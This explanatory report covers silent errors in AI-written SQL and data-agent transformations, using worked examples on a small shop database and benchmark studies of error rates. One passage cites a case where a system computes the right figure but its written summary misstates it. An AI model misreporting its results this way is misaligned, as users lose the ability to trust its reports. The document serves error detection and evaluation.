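# Detecting silent errors in AI-generated data transformations

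## Joins, filters, aggregations and the meaning of a silent error

A silent error in data analysis is a calculation that runs without an error message and returns a believable result that does not answer the intended question. Analysts made such errors long before AI systems wrote code, but people now describe in ordinary language what they want from their data, and an AI system writes the code that combines, filters and totals the tables. Each of these steps, which turns tables into another table or a number, is a data transformation. The person who asked may see only the final number, which makes an error hard to notice.

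### The systems that write the code

Text-to-SQL systems translate questions in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Researchers have worked on this translation for decades, and large language models have greatly improved it, according to *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of correct and faulty queries for testing error detection. The simplest of these systems write one query and stop.

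A data agent goes further by finding data, writing and running code over several steps, and reporting a result. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these agents, describes a run as a series of triples (*aᵢ*, *oᵢ*, *Dᵢ*), where *aᵢ* is an action, *oᵢ* is what the agent observes afterwards, and *Dᵢ* is the state of the data at that point. The observation is only a partial view of the data, perhaps a statistical summary or an error message, so an agent can damage rows it never inspects and carry on.

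Spreadsheets now have AI features too. Copilot in Excel can edit a workbook directly on request, according to Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?*; a plan mode sets out the steps first, and a chat mode keeps the responses out of the cells. Microsoft also offered a preview of a COPILOT function, which people could type into a cell like a formula and which returned an answer produced by the language model itself. Microsoft advised against using it for numerical calculations and recommended ordinary formulas such as SUM for anything that had to be accurate or reproducible. The company withdrew the function on September 14, 2026, according to its *COPILOT Function* page, though the Copilot pane remains. In December, Grumiaux (2026) reported in *Copilot dans Excel* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had admitted the models had not been good enough for Copilot to do truly complex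 work in Excel.

Surveys give a rough idea of how many people use AI for analysis. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed US workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they perform and which they regularly use generative AI for. Among workers who analyze data to identify trends or relationships, 57.5% use AI for that task, and among those who prepare data for analysis, 55.4% do. Both tasks rank in the survey's top ten for AI use, and no task exceeds 70%. These figures pool four survey waves from August 2025 to May 2026. Across all occupations, 45% of workers used generative AI for work in May 2026. Newer results in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* put that share at 40.5% in August, when workers used generative AI in 5.3% of all working hours.

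The task figures do not distinguish between a worker who had AI write a join and one who asked it to explain a chart, so they are only a loose guide to how many people rely on AI-written transformations. They may also be too low, because people can overlook AI built into other software, as Bick and colleagues point out. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026), which covers one vendor's customers, classified more than 100,000 Copilot chats from one week in February and put 49% under cognitive work, a category that includes creative thinking and problem-solving as well as analysis. In the company's separate survey of AI users, 86% said they treat AI output as a starting point and not a final answer, but a silent error gives them little to act on.

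### Three small tables

A small shop's database is enough to show how these errors arise. It has tables for customers, orders and the items in each order.

**customers**

| customer_id | name |
|---|---|
| A | Ana |
| B | Ben |
| C | Cho |

**orders**

| order_id | customer_id | amount | status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100 | completed |
| 2 | A | 50 | pending |
| 3 | B | 80 | completed |
| 4 | B | 40 | NULL |

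**items**

| item_id | order_id |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 |

Each column holds one kind of information, and each row describes one thing. A table's grain is the kind of thing each row describes, which is one order in `orders` and one item within an order in `items`. A key is a column whose value identifies a row, as `order_id` does in `orders`. The `items` table also has an `order_id` column, which links each item to its order. Values repeat in that column. For example, order 1 has three items, so the number 1 appears three times.

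NULL marks a missing value, which is different from zero or an empty piece of text. Order 4 has a NULL status. A clerk may have forgotten to enter one, or the order may have come from an older system without that column, but the table doesn't show the reason.

### Filters, aggregations and joins

A filter keeps only the rows for which a condition is true. The condition `status = 'completed'` keeps orders 1 and 3. In SQL, the result of comparing a value with NULL, which marks missing data, is unknown rather than true or false. Order 4 has no status, so it fails both `status = 'completed'` and the opposite condition, `status <> 'completed'` (`<>` means "is not equal to"). To find it, a query has to use `status IS NULL`.

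An aggregation condenses many rows into fewer, usually by adding, counting or averaging. This short query adds up all the orders:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM orders;
```

`FROM` names the table and `SELECT` names what to return. The result is 100 + 50 + 80 + 40 = 270, which correctly answers the question "What do all our orders add up to?" With the filter `WHERE status = 'completed'` added, the query returns 180. If `GROUP BY customer_id` replaces the filter and `customer_id` is added to the `SELECT`, the query returns one total per customer: $150 for Ana and $120 for Ben. This changes the grain, so each row now represents a customer who has ordered something. Cho has no row because `orders` contains nothing about her.

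A join combines rows from two tables where they match, most often on a key. An inner join keeps only the rows that match, so joining `customers` and `orders` gives four rows, two for Ana and two for Ben. A left join keeps every row of the first table and fills the missing values with NULL, so the same tables give five rows, the fifth being Cho with no order or amount. Which join is correct depends on the task. A list of customers to thank for their orders needs an inner join, while a list of all customers needs a left join.

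A join can also repeat a row that matches several rows in the other table, which is called fan-out. Joining `orders` to `items` produces seven rows, one per item, and the $100 from order 1 appears on three of them. This repetition inflates any later sum of the amounts. The column is still named `amount`, so it is easy to miss the change of grain from one row per order to one row per item.

### What counts as a silent error

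*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines silent errors as plausible but incorrect outputs with no explicit sign of failure. In one of its examples, a user wanted two top-five rankings side by side. The agent joined them without a condition for pairing the rows, so each of the five entries in one list matched all five in the other. The code ran and returned a well-formed table of 25 rows.

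Many papers on text-to-SQL use the term "semantic error". Liu and colleagues contrast it with a syntax error, where a query breaks the grammar of SQL or refers to a table or column that does not exist. If a query on the shop's database selects `order_amount` instead of `amount`, it stops immediately with an error message. This crash wastes time but does not produce a wrong figure.

Bad source data is a separate problem. If order 3 was worth $800 and someone typed 80, the query above still works correctly but the total is wrong, and inspecting the code won't reveal the error. Dutta and Moharir (2026) likewise point out in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* that a valid record of a computation does not guarantee that the underlying data are complete.

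The system may also compute the right result and then misreport it. Dutta and Moharir give the example of a query that returns region A and a written answer that names region B. In the shop, the query might return 270, the total of all orders, and the summary might read "completed orders came to $270". This is a misreport if the user wanted the total of all orders, because the calculation was right and only the summary is false. If the user wanted completed orders, it is a silent error, because the calculation was wrong and the summary makes the error hard to notice.

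A faulty query can even return the right number. Suppose the shop's owner asks how many customers have a completed order. The answer is two, Ana and Ben. A query that counts completed *orders* also returns two. Once Ana's pending order goes through, it will return three, though the number of customers has not changed. Liu and colleagues class such a query as a semantic error because it is right only for the data of the moment. Dutta and Moharir use the label "Correct Answer / Invalid Trace", the trace being the record of the computation, and measure how often it occurs among a system's correct answers:

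CAIT rate = (correct answers with an invalid trace) ÷ (all correct answers)

In one arm of their small trial, 11 of 20 correct answers fell into this class. Strictly, such a query becomes a silent error only when the data change and someone runs it again, since until then it has misled no one.

Usage in the field varies. Zhou and colleagues' term, "silent failures", also covers runs that time out without any meaningful output. The narrower term, "silent error", excludes these runs because they give the reader no result to believe.

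### Where the error comes from

Suppose the owner asks for the total value of completed orders, and the system returns $270 instead of $180. The system may have misread the request as asking for the total of all orders, or it may have read the request correctly but left the filter out of the code. Both errors produce the same query and the same figure. Only a record of the planned calculation, made before the system wrote the query, could show which one occurred.

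A request for "total sales" is harder because it allows several readings. The total is $270 if every order counts, $180 if only completed ones do, and $230 if the owner wants everything except the order with no status. A system that picks one of these without reporting the choice will sometimes pick the wrong one, however well it writes SQL.

Dutta and Moharir give an example of a business question where all of these problems can occur at once. An analyst asks for the region where active customers brought in the most revenue on average last quarter, with trial accounts left out. If the system plans to include trial accounts, it has misread an explicit instruction. The question is ambiguous about whether "quarter" means the calendar quarter or the company's fiscal quarter. If the system interprets the question correctly but joins customers to revenue by name, the error is in the code, because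 names can repeat or change. In each case the analyst still receives the name of a region, which doesn't show whether anything went wrong.

Which checks can catch an error depends on its source. If the system misreads a request, comparing the query with the system's own reading won't reveal the mistake, because the two agree. Asking the user can settle what "total sales" covers, but it won't detect a faulty join.

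### From the request to the reuse of a figure

The shop's owner asks for total sales, meaning completed orders, but the system interprets the phrase as all orders. The error then passes through six points where it could still be stopped.

| Point on the path | In the example | What could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "What were total sales?" | A question back to the owner: do unfinished orders count? |
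| Reading | Add up the amounts of all orders | The owner, if the system displays its reading |
| Query | `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders;` | A reviewer or second model that knows the shop's definition of sales, or a test built on that definition |
| Result | 270 | An automatic comparison with a trusted total |
| Reader | "Sales were $270" | Someone who knows roughly what the shop takes |
| Reuse | The figure goes into next year's budget | A colleague whose own figure disagrees |

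Silent errors are difficult to detect because the necessary knowledge is spread across different places. The owner knows what "sales" was supposed to mean but may be unable to read the query; Dutta and Moharir note that the people who use such answers often cannot reconstruct the computation. An automatic check can cover every row of every table, but it cannot compare the result with the owner's intention unless someone has written that intention down. A colleague who sees the figure in a budget three months later may have neither the request nor the code.

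A data agent runs queries in sequence, using the result of one as the input of the next. Zhou and colleagues warn that a silent failure often passes through several steps and stays hidden until the final result appears. Even when something breaks visibly, the error message may describe a late symptom and give little evidence about the step that caused it.

*Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) compared data that AI models had prepared from a long-running survey with a correct version. The weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, wrote scripts that ran without warnings and produced variables that looked well formed. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data exposed the errors. The study also ran six simple regressions, the usual next step with such data, and datasets from the best model, Gemma 4 31B, reproduced the correct coefficients in all six. So the errors are not inevitable. But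 people who ask an AI system to prepare data at work seldom have a correct version to compare it with, so they would have had no warning of the errors in the weakest model's files.

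## How a query can run and still be wrong

A database doesn't check whether a query answers the intended question, so a query with a wrong join or filter can run without an error. The shop's tables are small enough to work through the main errors by hand. Ana has a completed order for $100 and a pending order for $50. Ben has a completed order for $80 and a $40 order with no status. Cho has no orders.

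### Joins that repeat rows

Suppose the owner asks what all the orders add up to and how many items they contain. The answer needs both `orders` and `items`, and a natural first attempt joins the tables and then totals the result:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount), COUNT(*)
FROM orders o
JOIN items i ON i.order_id = o.order_id;
```

The letters `o` and `i` are short names for the tables. The query returns $550 and 7 items. The item count is right, but the orders total only $270.

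The extra $280 comes from fan-out. A join pairs every row on the left with every row on the right that has the same key. If a key value *k* occurs *Lₖ* times on the left and *Rₖ* times on the right, it produces *Lₖ* × *Rₖ* rows, so the size of the whole join is:

rows = Σₖ (*Lₖ* × *Rₖ*)

Each of the four order numbers occurs once in `orders`, and they occur three, one, two and one times in `items`. The join therefore has (1 × 3) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 7 rows. Each order's amount appears once per item, so the total becomes (3 × 100) + (1 × 50) + (2 × 80) + (1 × 40) = 550. The average order value also changes, from $67.50 to about $78.57, because orders with many items now carry more weight. The largest and smallest amounts stay the same.

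The correct query counts the items of each order first, so that both sides of the join have one row per order:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount), SUM(i.n)
FROM orders o
JOIN (SELECT order_id, COUNT(*) AS n
      FROM items
      GROUP BY order_id) i
  ON i.order_id = o.order_id;
```

This returns $270 and 7. Changing the first query to use `SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)`, which adds each different amount once, also returns $270, but only because no two orders cost the same. If Ben's last order had cost $50 instead of $40, the true total would be $280 and the changed query would return $230.

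Fan-out gets worse when the join key repeats in both tables. *Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) gives the example of a report that combines two sales tables. One records revenue by customer, sales channel and date, and the other records units sold by customer, product and date. Joining them on customer and date pairs every channel with every product. If a customer bought three products through two channels in one day, the join produces 2 × 3 = 6 rows, so the report triples that customer's revenue for the day and doubles the units. Grouping by customer and date at the end hides the repetition because it returns the expected one row for each customer and date. Small test data can also hide it, because the join repeats no rows when a customer has only one channel and one product per day.

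Karayannidis also gives a rule for the grain of a joined table. The columns that identify a row are those that identify a row in the left table, plus any beyond the join key that identify a row in the right table. In the sales report, these are customer, channel and date, plus product. This grain is finer than that of either input, so anyone who knows the keys can predict the fan-out without looking at the data.

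A join with no condition treats every row as if it had the same key. Joining the shop's three customers to its four orders this way gives 3 × 4 = 12 rows and a total of $810. Yan and colleagues describe two top-five rankings that turned into 25 rows in the same way.

### Joins that lose rows or match the wrong ones

The row-count formula also covers lost rows. Cho occurs once in `customers` and never in `orders`, and 1 × 0 = 0, so an inner join drops her. This matters if the owner asks for the average completed revenue per customer and wants to include customers who have bought nothing:

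```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) / COUNT(DISTINCT c.customer_id)
FROM customers c
JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE o.status = 'completed';
```

The query divides $180 by two customers and returns $90. The correct answer is $60, which a left join produces:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) / COUNT(DISTINCT c.customer_id)
FROM customers c
LEFT JOIN orders o
  ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
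 AND o.status = 'completed';
```

If the status condition stays in a `WHERE` clause after the left join, the database first adds a row for Cho with a NULL status and then removes it, because NULL does not equal `'completed'`. The result is $90 again, even though the query uses the correct type of join.

*Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents HeroSQL, a system for checking generated queries, describes a similar error. The task, taken from the widely used text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD, was to list the names and writing scores of schools that opened after 1991 or closed before 2000. The generated query used an inner join between the schools and their test scores, which dropped every school without a score. The reference query, which the benchmark treats as the right answer, used a left join.

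Rows can also disappear when a key is missing. An inner join drops an order with no `customer_id` because it matches no customer, and a chain of inner joins can lose more rows at each step. Karayannidis calls this by its established name, "chasm trap", and recommends either joins that keep unmatched rows or an "unknown" record for those rows to match. The key definitions show where this could happen, but the actual loss depends on which values are missing.

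A join on the wrong key can lose some rows and match others by accident. Suppose the owner asks how many items the completed orders contain. The correct condition, `i.order_id = o.order_id`, gives five. A query that uses `i.item_id = o.order_id` returns two, because items 1 and 3 happen to have the same numbers as the completed orders. *A Study of In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (Shen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a generated query for a trading card database that matched `cards.id` with `sets.id`. The columns have the same name, but one identifies a card and the other a set of cards. The query should have matched `cards.setCode` with `sets.code`.

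Even a real connection between two tables can be the wrong one to use. In another example from Shen and colleagues, a query on a bank's database linked clients to accounts through the district that both tables refer to, rather than through the separate table that records which client has which account. By the row-count formula, a district with 50 clients and 40 accounts would produce 2,000 pairs, most of them matching a client with an unrelated account.

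### Filters that keep the wrong rows

The owner asks for the total of all orders that are not pending, and wants to include the order with no status. The filter `status <> 'pending'` returns $180 because it drops order 4, whose status is NULL. The correct filter, `status <> 'pending' OR status IS NULL`, returns $220. Since $180 is also the correct total for completed orders, checking the result against that figure would not reveal the error.

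Missing values can also come first in a sorted list. Shen and colleagues point out that SQLite, the database program they used for their tests, treats NULL as the smallest value. A query that sorts release dates in ascending order to find the oldest card can therefore return a card with no date.

A query may also filter for a value that the column does not contain. One question in the HeroSQL paper is how many directly funded schools in Fresno had no more than 250 test takers. The generated query used `City = 'Fres'`, while the reference query has `County Name` equal to `'Fresno'`. Both the value and the column were wrong, so with only the spelling corrected, the query would have counted schools in the city instead of the county. If no school matches, the query returns 0, which is a believable count.

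Mismatched capitalization can have the same effect. Shen and colleagues found a query that looked for the status `'legal'` in a column that contains only `'Legal'`, `'Banned'` and `'Restricted'`. In the shop, the filter `status = 'complete'` would match nothing either. A count would then return 0, but a sum would return NULL, which looks more suspicious.

Models sometimes add a filter that nobody asked for. Qiu and colleagues show a query generated to find the school with the highest average SAT reading score. The query already ranked schools by a column of reading scores, but it also included the condition `rtype = 'Reading'`, which is not in the reference query.

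Date filters can cause errors at the edges of a period. Suppose the shop also recorded when each order arrived, and the two completed orders came in on March 10 and at 2 p.m. on March 31. The condition `BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31'` gives $100 for completed orders in March. A date without a time means the start of that day, so the filter excludes almost all of March 31. The correct condition selects times on or after March 1 and before April 1, which gives $180.

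A mismatched date format can also produce a wrong result. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a query looks for courses that started after `'01/01/23'` in a column that holds dates such as `2023-01-01`. If the database compares them as text, any date that starts with 1 or 2 sorts after one that starts with 0, so the filter keeps every course.

Some filters depend on a second query inside the first. The owner wants the total of all orders from customers who have completed at least one, which includes both Ana and Ben:

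```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = (SELECT customer_id
                     FROM orders
                     WHERE status = 'completed');
```

The inner query returns two customers, but `=` compares with only one value. SQLite silently takes the first, Ana, and returns $150. With `IN` instead of `=`, the query returns the correct $270. PostgreSQL stops the faulty version with an error, so whether this mistake is silent depends on the database.

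Even a column that does not exist can slip through. This query should return the total of Ana's orders:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE order_id IN (SELECT order_id
                   FROM customers
                   WHERE name = 'Ana');
```

The `customers` table has no `order_id`, so the database uses the one from the outer query. The condition then compares each `order_id` with itself, so it is always true, and the query returns $270 instead of $150. The correct query uses `customer_id` in both places. Shen and colleagues found this error in a generated query on the bank's database.

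A query can also omit a filter it needs. If the shop's developer had created Ben's account to test the checkout, real completed revenue would be $100 instead of $180. The correct query would need `customer_id <> 'B'`, but nothing in the tables marks the account as a test. Liu and colleagues distinguish between omitted conditions stated in the question and those only implied. A test account identified in neither the question nor the data is harder still to exclude, because the system would need access to the shop's own rules.

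### Aggregations that answer another question

An aggregation can use exactly the right rows and still count or average the wrong thing. These examples all use the `orders` table:

| Question | Wrong SQL | Result | Right SQL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many customers have ordered? | `COUNT(customer_id)` | 4 | `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)` | 2 |
| How many orders are there? | `COUNT(status)` | 3 | `COUNT(*)` | 4 |
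| How much has the average customer with an order spent? | `AVG(amount)` | $67.50 | `SUM(amount) / COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)` | $135 |
| What share of orders is completed? | `SUM(status = 'completed') / COUNT(*)` | 0 | `1.0 * SUM(status = 'completed') / COUNT(*)` | 0.5 |

In the first row, the wrong query counts Ana and Ben once for each order. Shen and colleagues give a similar example from chemistry. The question is how many molecules have a triple bond, but the generated query counts rows instead of distinct molecules.

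The second error comes from the missing status. `COUNT(*)` counts all rows, while `COUNT(status)` skips those where the status is NULL. *SQLStructEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model asked to count singers by country may write `COUNT(*)` in one attempt and `COUNT(Singer_ID)` in another. The two queries return the same counts as long as every singer has an ID. Other pairs of queries return the same results on a test database but different results once the data change.

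The third query averages over orders although the question is about customers. A query can also sum a column that should be averaged. If the shop had 100 newsletter subscribers in January, 110 in February and 120 in March, adding the monthly figures gives 330, which counts many people three times. The average for the quarter is 110.

The last error occurs because SQLite drops the fraction when it divides one whole number by another. A share of 0 may look suspicious, but other results do not. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the query returned 1 when the correct ratio was 1.416.

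Grouping at the wrong grain can return the right name with the wrong amount. The owner asks which customer has spent the most, and how much. A query that groups by `customer_id` and `status` and takes the largest total returns Ana and $100, because it puts her pending order in a separate group. Grouping by `customer_id` alone returns Ana and $150.

Karayannidis describes a grain error from a real data pipeline. Every day, a source system sent a full list of the lines in each order, and a deleted line stopped appearing. The pipeline kept the latest version of each line. If an order had two lines on Monday and one on Tuesday, the pipeline still reported both, because Monday's version of the deleted line was the latest. The correct method keeps only the lines on the latest list for each order.

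Taking the largest value instead of counting the values can be just as hard to see. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?* (Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas, 2026) describes a test on a BIRD question about which year had the most motor races. The reference query counts the rounds in each year, while a query from Claude Opus 4.5 took the highest round number. Both methods give the same answer if every season numbers its rounds from 1 without gaps. The error came partly from the benchmark's hint, which stated that the most races "refers to max(round)".

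A query can also do the right calculation on the wrong column, when two columns look similar. In one BIRD database, two related tables each have a `date` column, and Shen and colleagues cite this as a reason that models choose the wrong table. They also found a query for the fastest lap speed that used a column storing numbers as text. Text comparison puts `91.610` above `257.320` because 9 comes after 2. The benchmark's reference query was also wrong in this case.

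### Two ways of sorting the errors

Liu and colleagues sort errors by the part of the query that needs correction. Their scheme has 9 categories and 31 subcategories:

| Category | Subcategories | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 3 | A wrong, missing or unnecessary column |
| Table | 5 | A wrong table, join type or join condition |
| Value | 2 | A value or date format that does not match the data |
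| Operator | 2 | "More than" instead of "at least", or AND instead of OR |
| Condition | 4 | A missing, wrong or unnecessary filter |
| Function | 7 | Misuse of a function such as SUM or ROUND |
| Clause | 2 | A missing or unnecessary GROUP BY, HAVING or ORDER BY |
| Subquery | 3 | A missing or unsuitable query within the query |
| Other | 3 | A DISTINCT or sorting error, or a query that needs rewriting |

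The collection contains 999 wrong and 1,019 correct queries that three text-to-SQL systems wrote for BIRD questions. Two PhD students independently labelled the errors, and a query could have more than one. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.78). Column and table errors were the most common, but filter and value errors were also frequent.

This scheme helps with repairs but is less useful for identifying how an error changed a figure. Fan-out has no category of its own, so a reviewer could label the error behind the inflated $550 as an unnecessary table or as a misuse of SUM, depending on how they would fix it. The labels therefore cannot be used to count how often a join inflated a total.

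Shen and colleagues grouped errors mainly by what someone needs to know to notice them. Syntax and schema errors usually stop the query. A reader can spot a logic error, such as a division that drops the fraction, from the query alone. Noticing a convention error requires knowledge of the database, for instance that no card has the status `'legal'`. Noticing a semantic error, in their narrower use of the term, also requires knowing what the user asked, for instance to tell that `SUM(amount)` should have been an average.

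In one study, researchers spent about 840 person-hours sorting 4,602 queries that had failed the benchmarks' checks into 29 types. Five types cover cases where the generated query was not really at fault, such as when the reference query was wrong, and two hold queries that fit no other type. Semantic errors made up 30.9% of the true errors. Another 39.9% fit no specific type, mostly because the query needed a complete rewrite.

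These proportions are now mainly of historical interest, because the systems used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Just switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o cut semantic errors by 48.7% to 80.4%, depending on the system and benchmark. But in one system's answers to BIRD questions, the mistaken use of `=` instead of `IN` rose from 15 cases to 22. The same system made 38 of the 41 errors of this type across both benchmarks. The researchers attribute that concentration to the system's instructions, which covered how to split a question into parts but not how to merge them.

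### What the newer breakdowns add

Eizaguirre and colleagues applied the same 29 error types to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. They ran 10 BIRD questions 50 times on each of 11 models. Of the 5,500 results, 930 differed from the expected output, and the researchers found 1,730 errors in those 930. More than a third of the errors, 627, were only extra columns beside the correct data. A reader can usually ignore an extra column, so the researchers propose counting such results as valid. Wrong filters and join types are more serious, because they change the number of rows and the user may not notice. With only ten questions, one badly worded question can shift the proportions considerably.

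*Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) reports a very different mix of errors. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini 500 questions about a standard Oracle test database with eight tables. Their system supplied the real table and column names and checked that the generated query used them correctly. Thirteen queries crashed, and another 174 ran but returned a wrong result. From the outputs, the researchers estimated that 60–70% of these silent errors involved the scope of an aggregation, such as a missing grouping column. Joins on the wrong keys accounted for 15–20%, and omitted or reversed filters for another 15–20%.

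These shares are estimates, not counts of labelled queries. They also depend on the questions, which the team wrote itself. It classed 300 of the 500 as complex, and those 300 produced 178 of the 187 failures, including crashes. The study is recent, but GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model.

The setup probably explains part of the difference from the earlier collections, where wrong columns and tables were common. A system that receives the correct names for eight well-organized tables has fewer chances to choose the wrong one, so a larger share of its remaining errors will involve grouping and calculation. At a company with hundreds of similar tables, choosing the wrong one could account for a larger share. An organization therefore can't use any of these breakdowns to predict which error will be most common in its own data.

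The same kinds of errors occur in the benchmarks' reference queries. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) lists mishandled missing values, wrong joins and filters, and missing grouping columns among the errors its researchers corrected. One reference query miscounted movies without ratings because it lacked a join to the ratings table. Another counted users without `DISTINCT`, which mattered because the researchers used reference queries to train a model, and a model that learns to match this query learns to count the same person twice.

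## How often AI systems return silent errors

Estimates of how often silent errors occur come almost entirely from benchmarks, because researchers need a known answer to tell when a plausible one is wrong. Yan and colleagues provide the most direct estimate, from a study of DS-STAR, a data agent that repeatedly checks its own plan, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. KramaBench has 104 questions about large collections of mixed files, DA-Code has 500 data preparation, machine learning and exploration tasks, and DABStep has 450 questions about financial data. The agent scored zero on 580 of the tasks. In 405 of these (69.8%), it returned a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure.

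### Failures, deliveries and tasks

The 69.8% figure is the share of failures that were silent, not the share of answers that were wrong. Studying zero-scored runs is a sensible way to learn how an agent fails, but the resulting percentage doesn't measure how far a user can trust an answer. An agent that failed only once in 1,000 tasks would have a rate of 100% if that failure was silent.

The same 405 errors give lower rates when divided by other totals. DS-STAR returned no result in 84 runs, which leaves 970 deliveries.

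| What the rate describes | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that looked normal | 405 ÷ 580 | 69.8% |
| Delivered results that were silently wrong | 405 ÷ 970 | 41.8% |
| Tasks that ended in a silent error | 405 ÷ 1,054 | 38.4% |

The 41.8% figure is the most useful one for someone who has just received a result, but it depends heavily on task difficulty. DS-STAR answered 32.9% of the DABStep questions correctly, so that benchmark accounts for roughly 300 of the 580 zero scores. Most DABStep questions are hard, and the agent solved 22.8% of the hard ones and 86.1% of the easy ones. Someone who asks mainly simple questions should therefore see far fewer silent errors.

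The audit also left out every run that scored above zero, even if part of the result was wrong, so it may have missed some errors. It could also have counted a correct result as a silent error if the benchmark's own answer was wrong. All the audited runs used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The team compared DS-STAR with its own system, which adds automatic checks and made fewer silent errors, though still 289.

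Yan and colleagues assigned each silent error one main cause. The agent had used the wrong data or the wrong scope in 17.6% of delivered results, and had transformed the data incorrectly in another 12.4%. The other causes, which were wrong calculations, faulty output and unsupported data, together accounted for 11.8%. So about two in five silent errors came from using the wrong data or scope, and a reviewer who checked only the joins and sums could have missed them.

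### Where a stronger model went wrong

In *DataSpace*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) traced a stronger model's failures on a different kind of test, made up of 410 tasks. Each task gives an agent a question and a folder of typically 20 files, which may include databases, long documents and videos. The agent has to return a complete table, and a single extra column makes the answer wrong. Grok 4.5 did best of the six models, with 66.34% of tasks correct, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 64.63% and Claude Sonnet 5 got 32.93%.

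Grok 4.5 failed 138 tasks, and the researchers examined 136 of them. For each one, they used GPT-5.6 Sol to suggest the earliest uncorrected mistake that determined the outcome, and a researcher checked the suggestion against the record of the run.

| Where the decisive mistake occurred | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling the final output | 71 | 52.2% |
| Understanding the task | 31 | 22.8% |
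| Interpreting the values, such as their units | 12 | 8.8% |
| Reading values from the right source | 9 | 6.6% |
| Filtering, joining or calculating | 5 | 3.7% |
| Finishing the run | 5 | 3.7% |
| Choosing a source | 3 | 2.2% |

Most of the 71 output failures would do little harm at work. In 60 of them, the agent found the right result but submitted it with extra or missing columns, which a reader would probably notice.

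Excluding those 60 failures and the 13 runs that submitted nothing leaves 63 failures, which gives a rough estimate of the silent-error rate of about 15% of all 410 tasks. This estimate still includes some harmless formatting mistakes. It isn't directly comparable with DS-STAR's 38.4%, because the tasks, models and scoring all differ.

Misread tasks are more worrying because the resulting table can look complete. In 17 cases, Grok 4.5 misinterpreted what the output should contain or what each row should represent, and in 13 it misinterpreted a condition, period or group. Only five failures came from a faulty filter, join or calculation after the agent had interpreted the task correctly. Joins still seem to cause trouble, since all six models did worse on tasks that required one, by 9.7 to 19.8 percentage points. Those tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

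The software around a model also affects the error rate. Li and colleagues ran one model, MiMo-V2.5, in five agent programs, and its accuracy ranged from 30.98% to 46.34%. A company that buys a data agent therefore can't infer the agent's error rate from its model alone.

### The latest benchmark scores

*Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) reports a top score of 82% on BIRD's leaderboard, scores in the mid-80s for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and 92.96% for people. Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained their own model on expert-verified examples, and it scored above the human level.

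Scores have risen quickly. In an earlier comparison by Google, reported in The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, Google's specialized system, Gemini-SQL2, led with 80.04%, while GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%. The test conditions may have differed, so the gap between these scores and the newer ones only roughly measures progress.

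Spider 2.0, another well-known text-to-SQL benchmark, uses larger databases, often with more than 1,000 columns. On its 547-question Snow version, the top three systems score 90.31, 86.28 and 84.10, according to XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* page. An agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, scored 23.58. XLANG Lab has published the expected answers so that teams can test their own systems, but teams could also use them to tune a system to these questions.

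Execution accuracy, the usual measure, can count a wrong query as correct or a correct query as wrong. A system that scores 85% on BIRD is therefore not necessarily wrong 15% of the time. Most of its errors are likely to be silent, since few generated queries crash.

### Lucky matches and unfair failures

To calculate execution accuracy, a program runs the generated query and the reference query on the same database and compares the results:

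execution accuracy = (questions on which the results match) ÷ (all questions)

Some matching queries are wrong, and some queries that don't match are right. With each group expressed as a share of all questions, the true accuracy is:

true accuracy = execution accuracy − wrong queries that match + right queries that don't

The score equals the true accuracy only if the two groups happen to be the same size. Even then, it misjudges individual queries.

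A wrong query returns the same result as the reference query when the test data don't expose the mistake, as with `SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)` in the shop example. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ParSEval* that a single fixed database often misses errors that appear only with duplicates or missing values. Their tool generates several test databases and looks for one on which the two queries return different results.

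In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) had to change the data for 6 of 100 BIRD questions because the existing data didn't reveal query errors. One question asked which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The reference query sorted lap times as text but still returned the right driver on the existing data. They added a lap of 11:00.365, which is much slower than 1:30 but comes before it in text order, so the query now returns the wrong driver.

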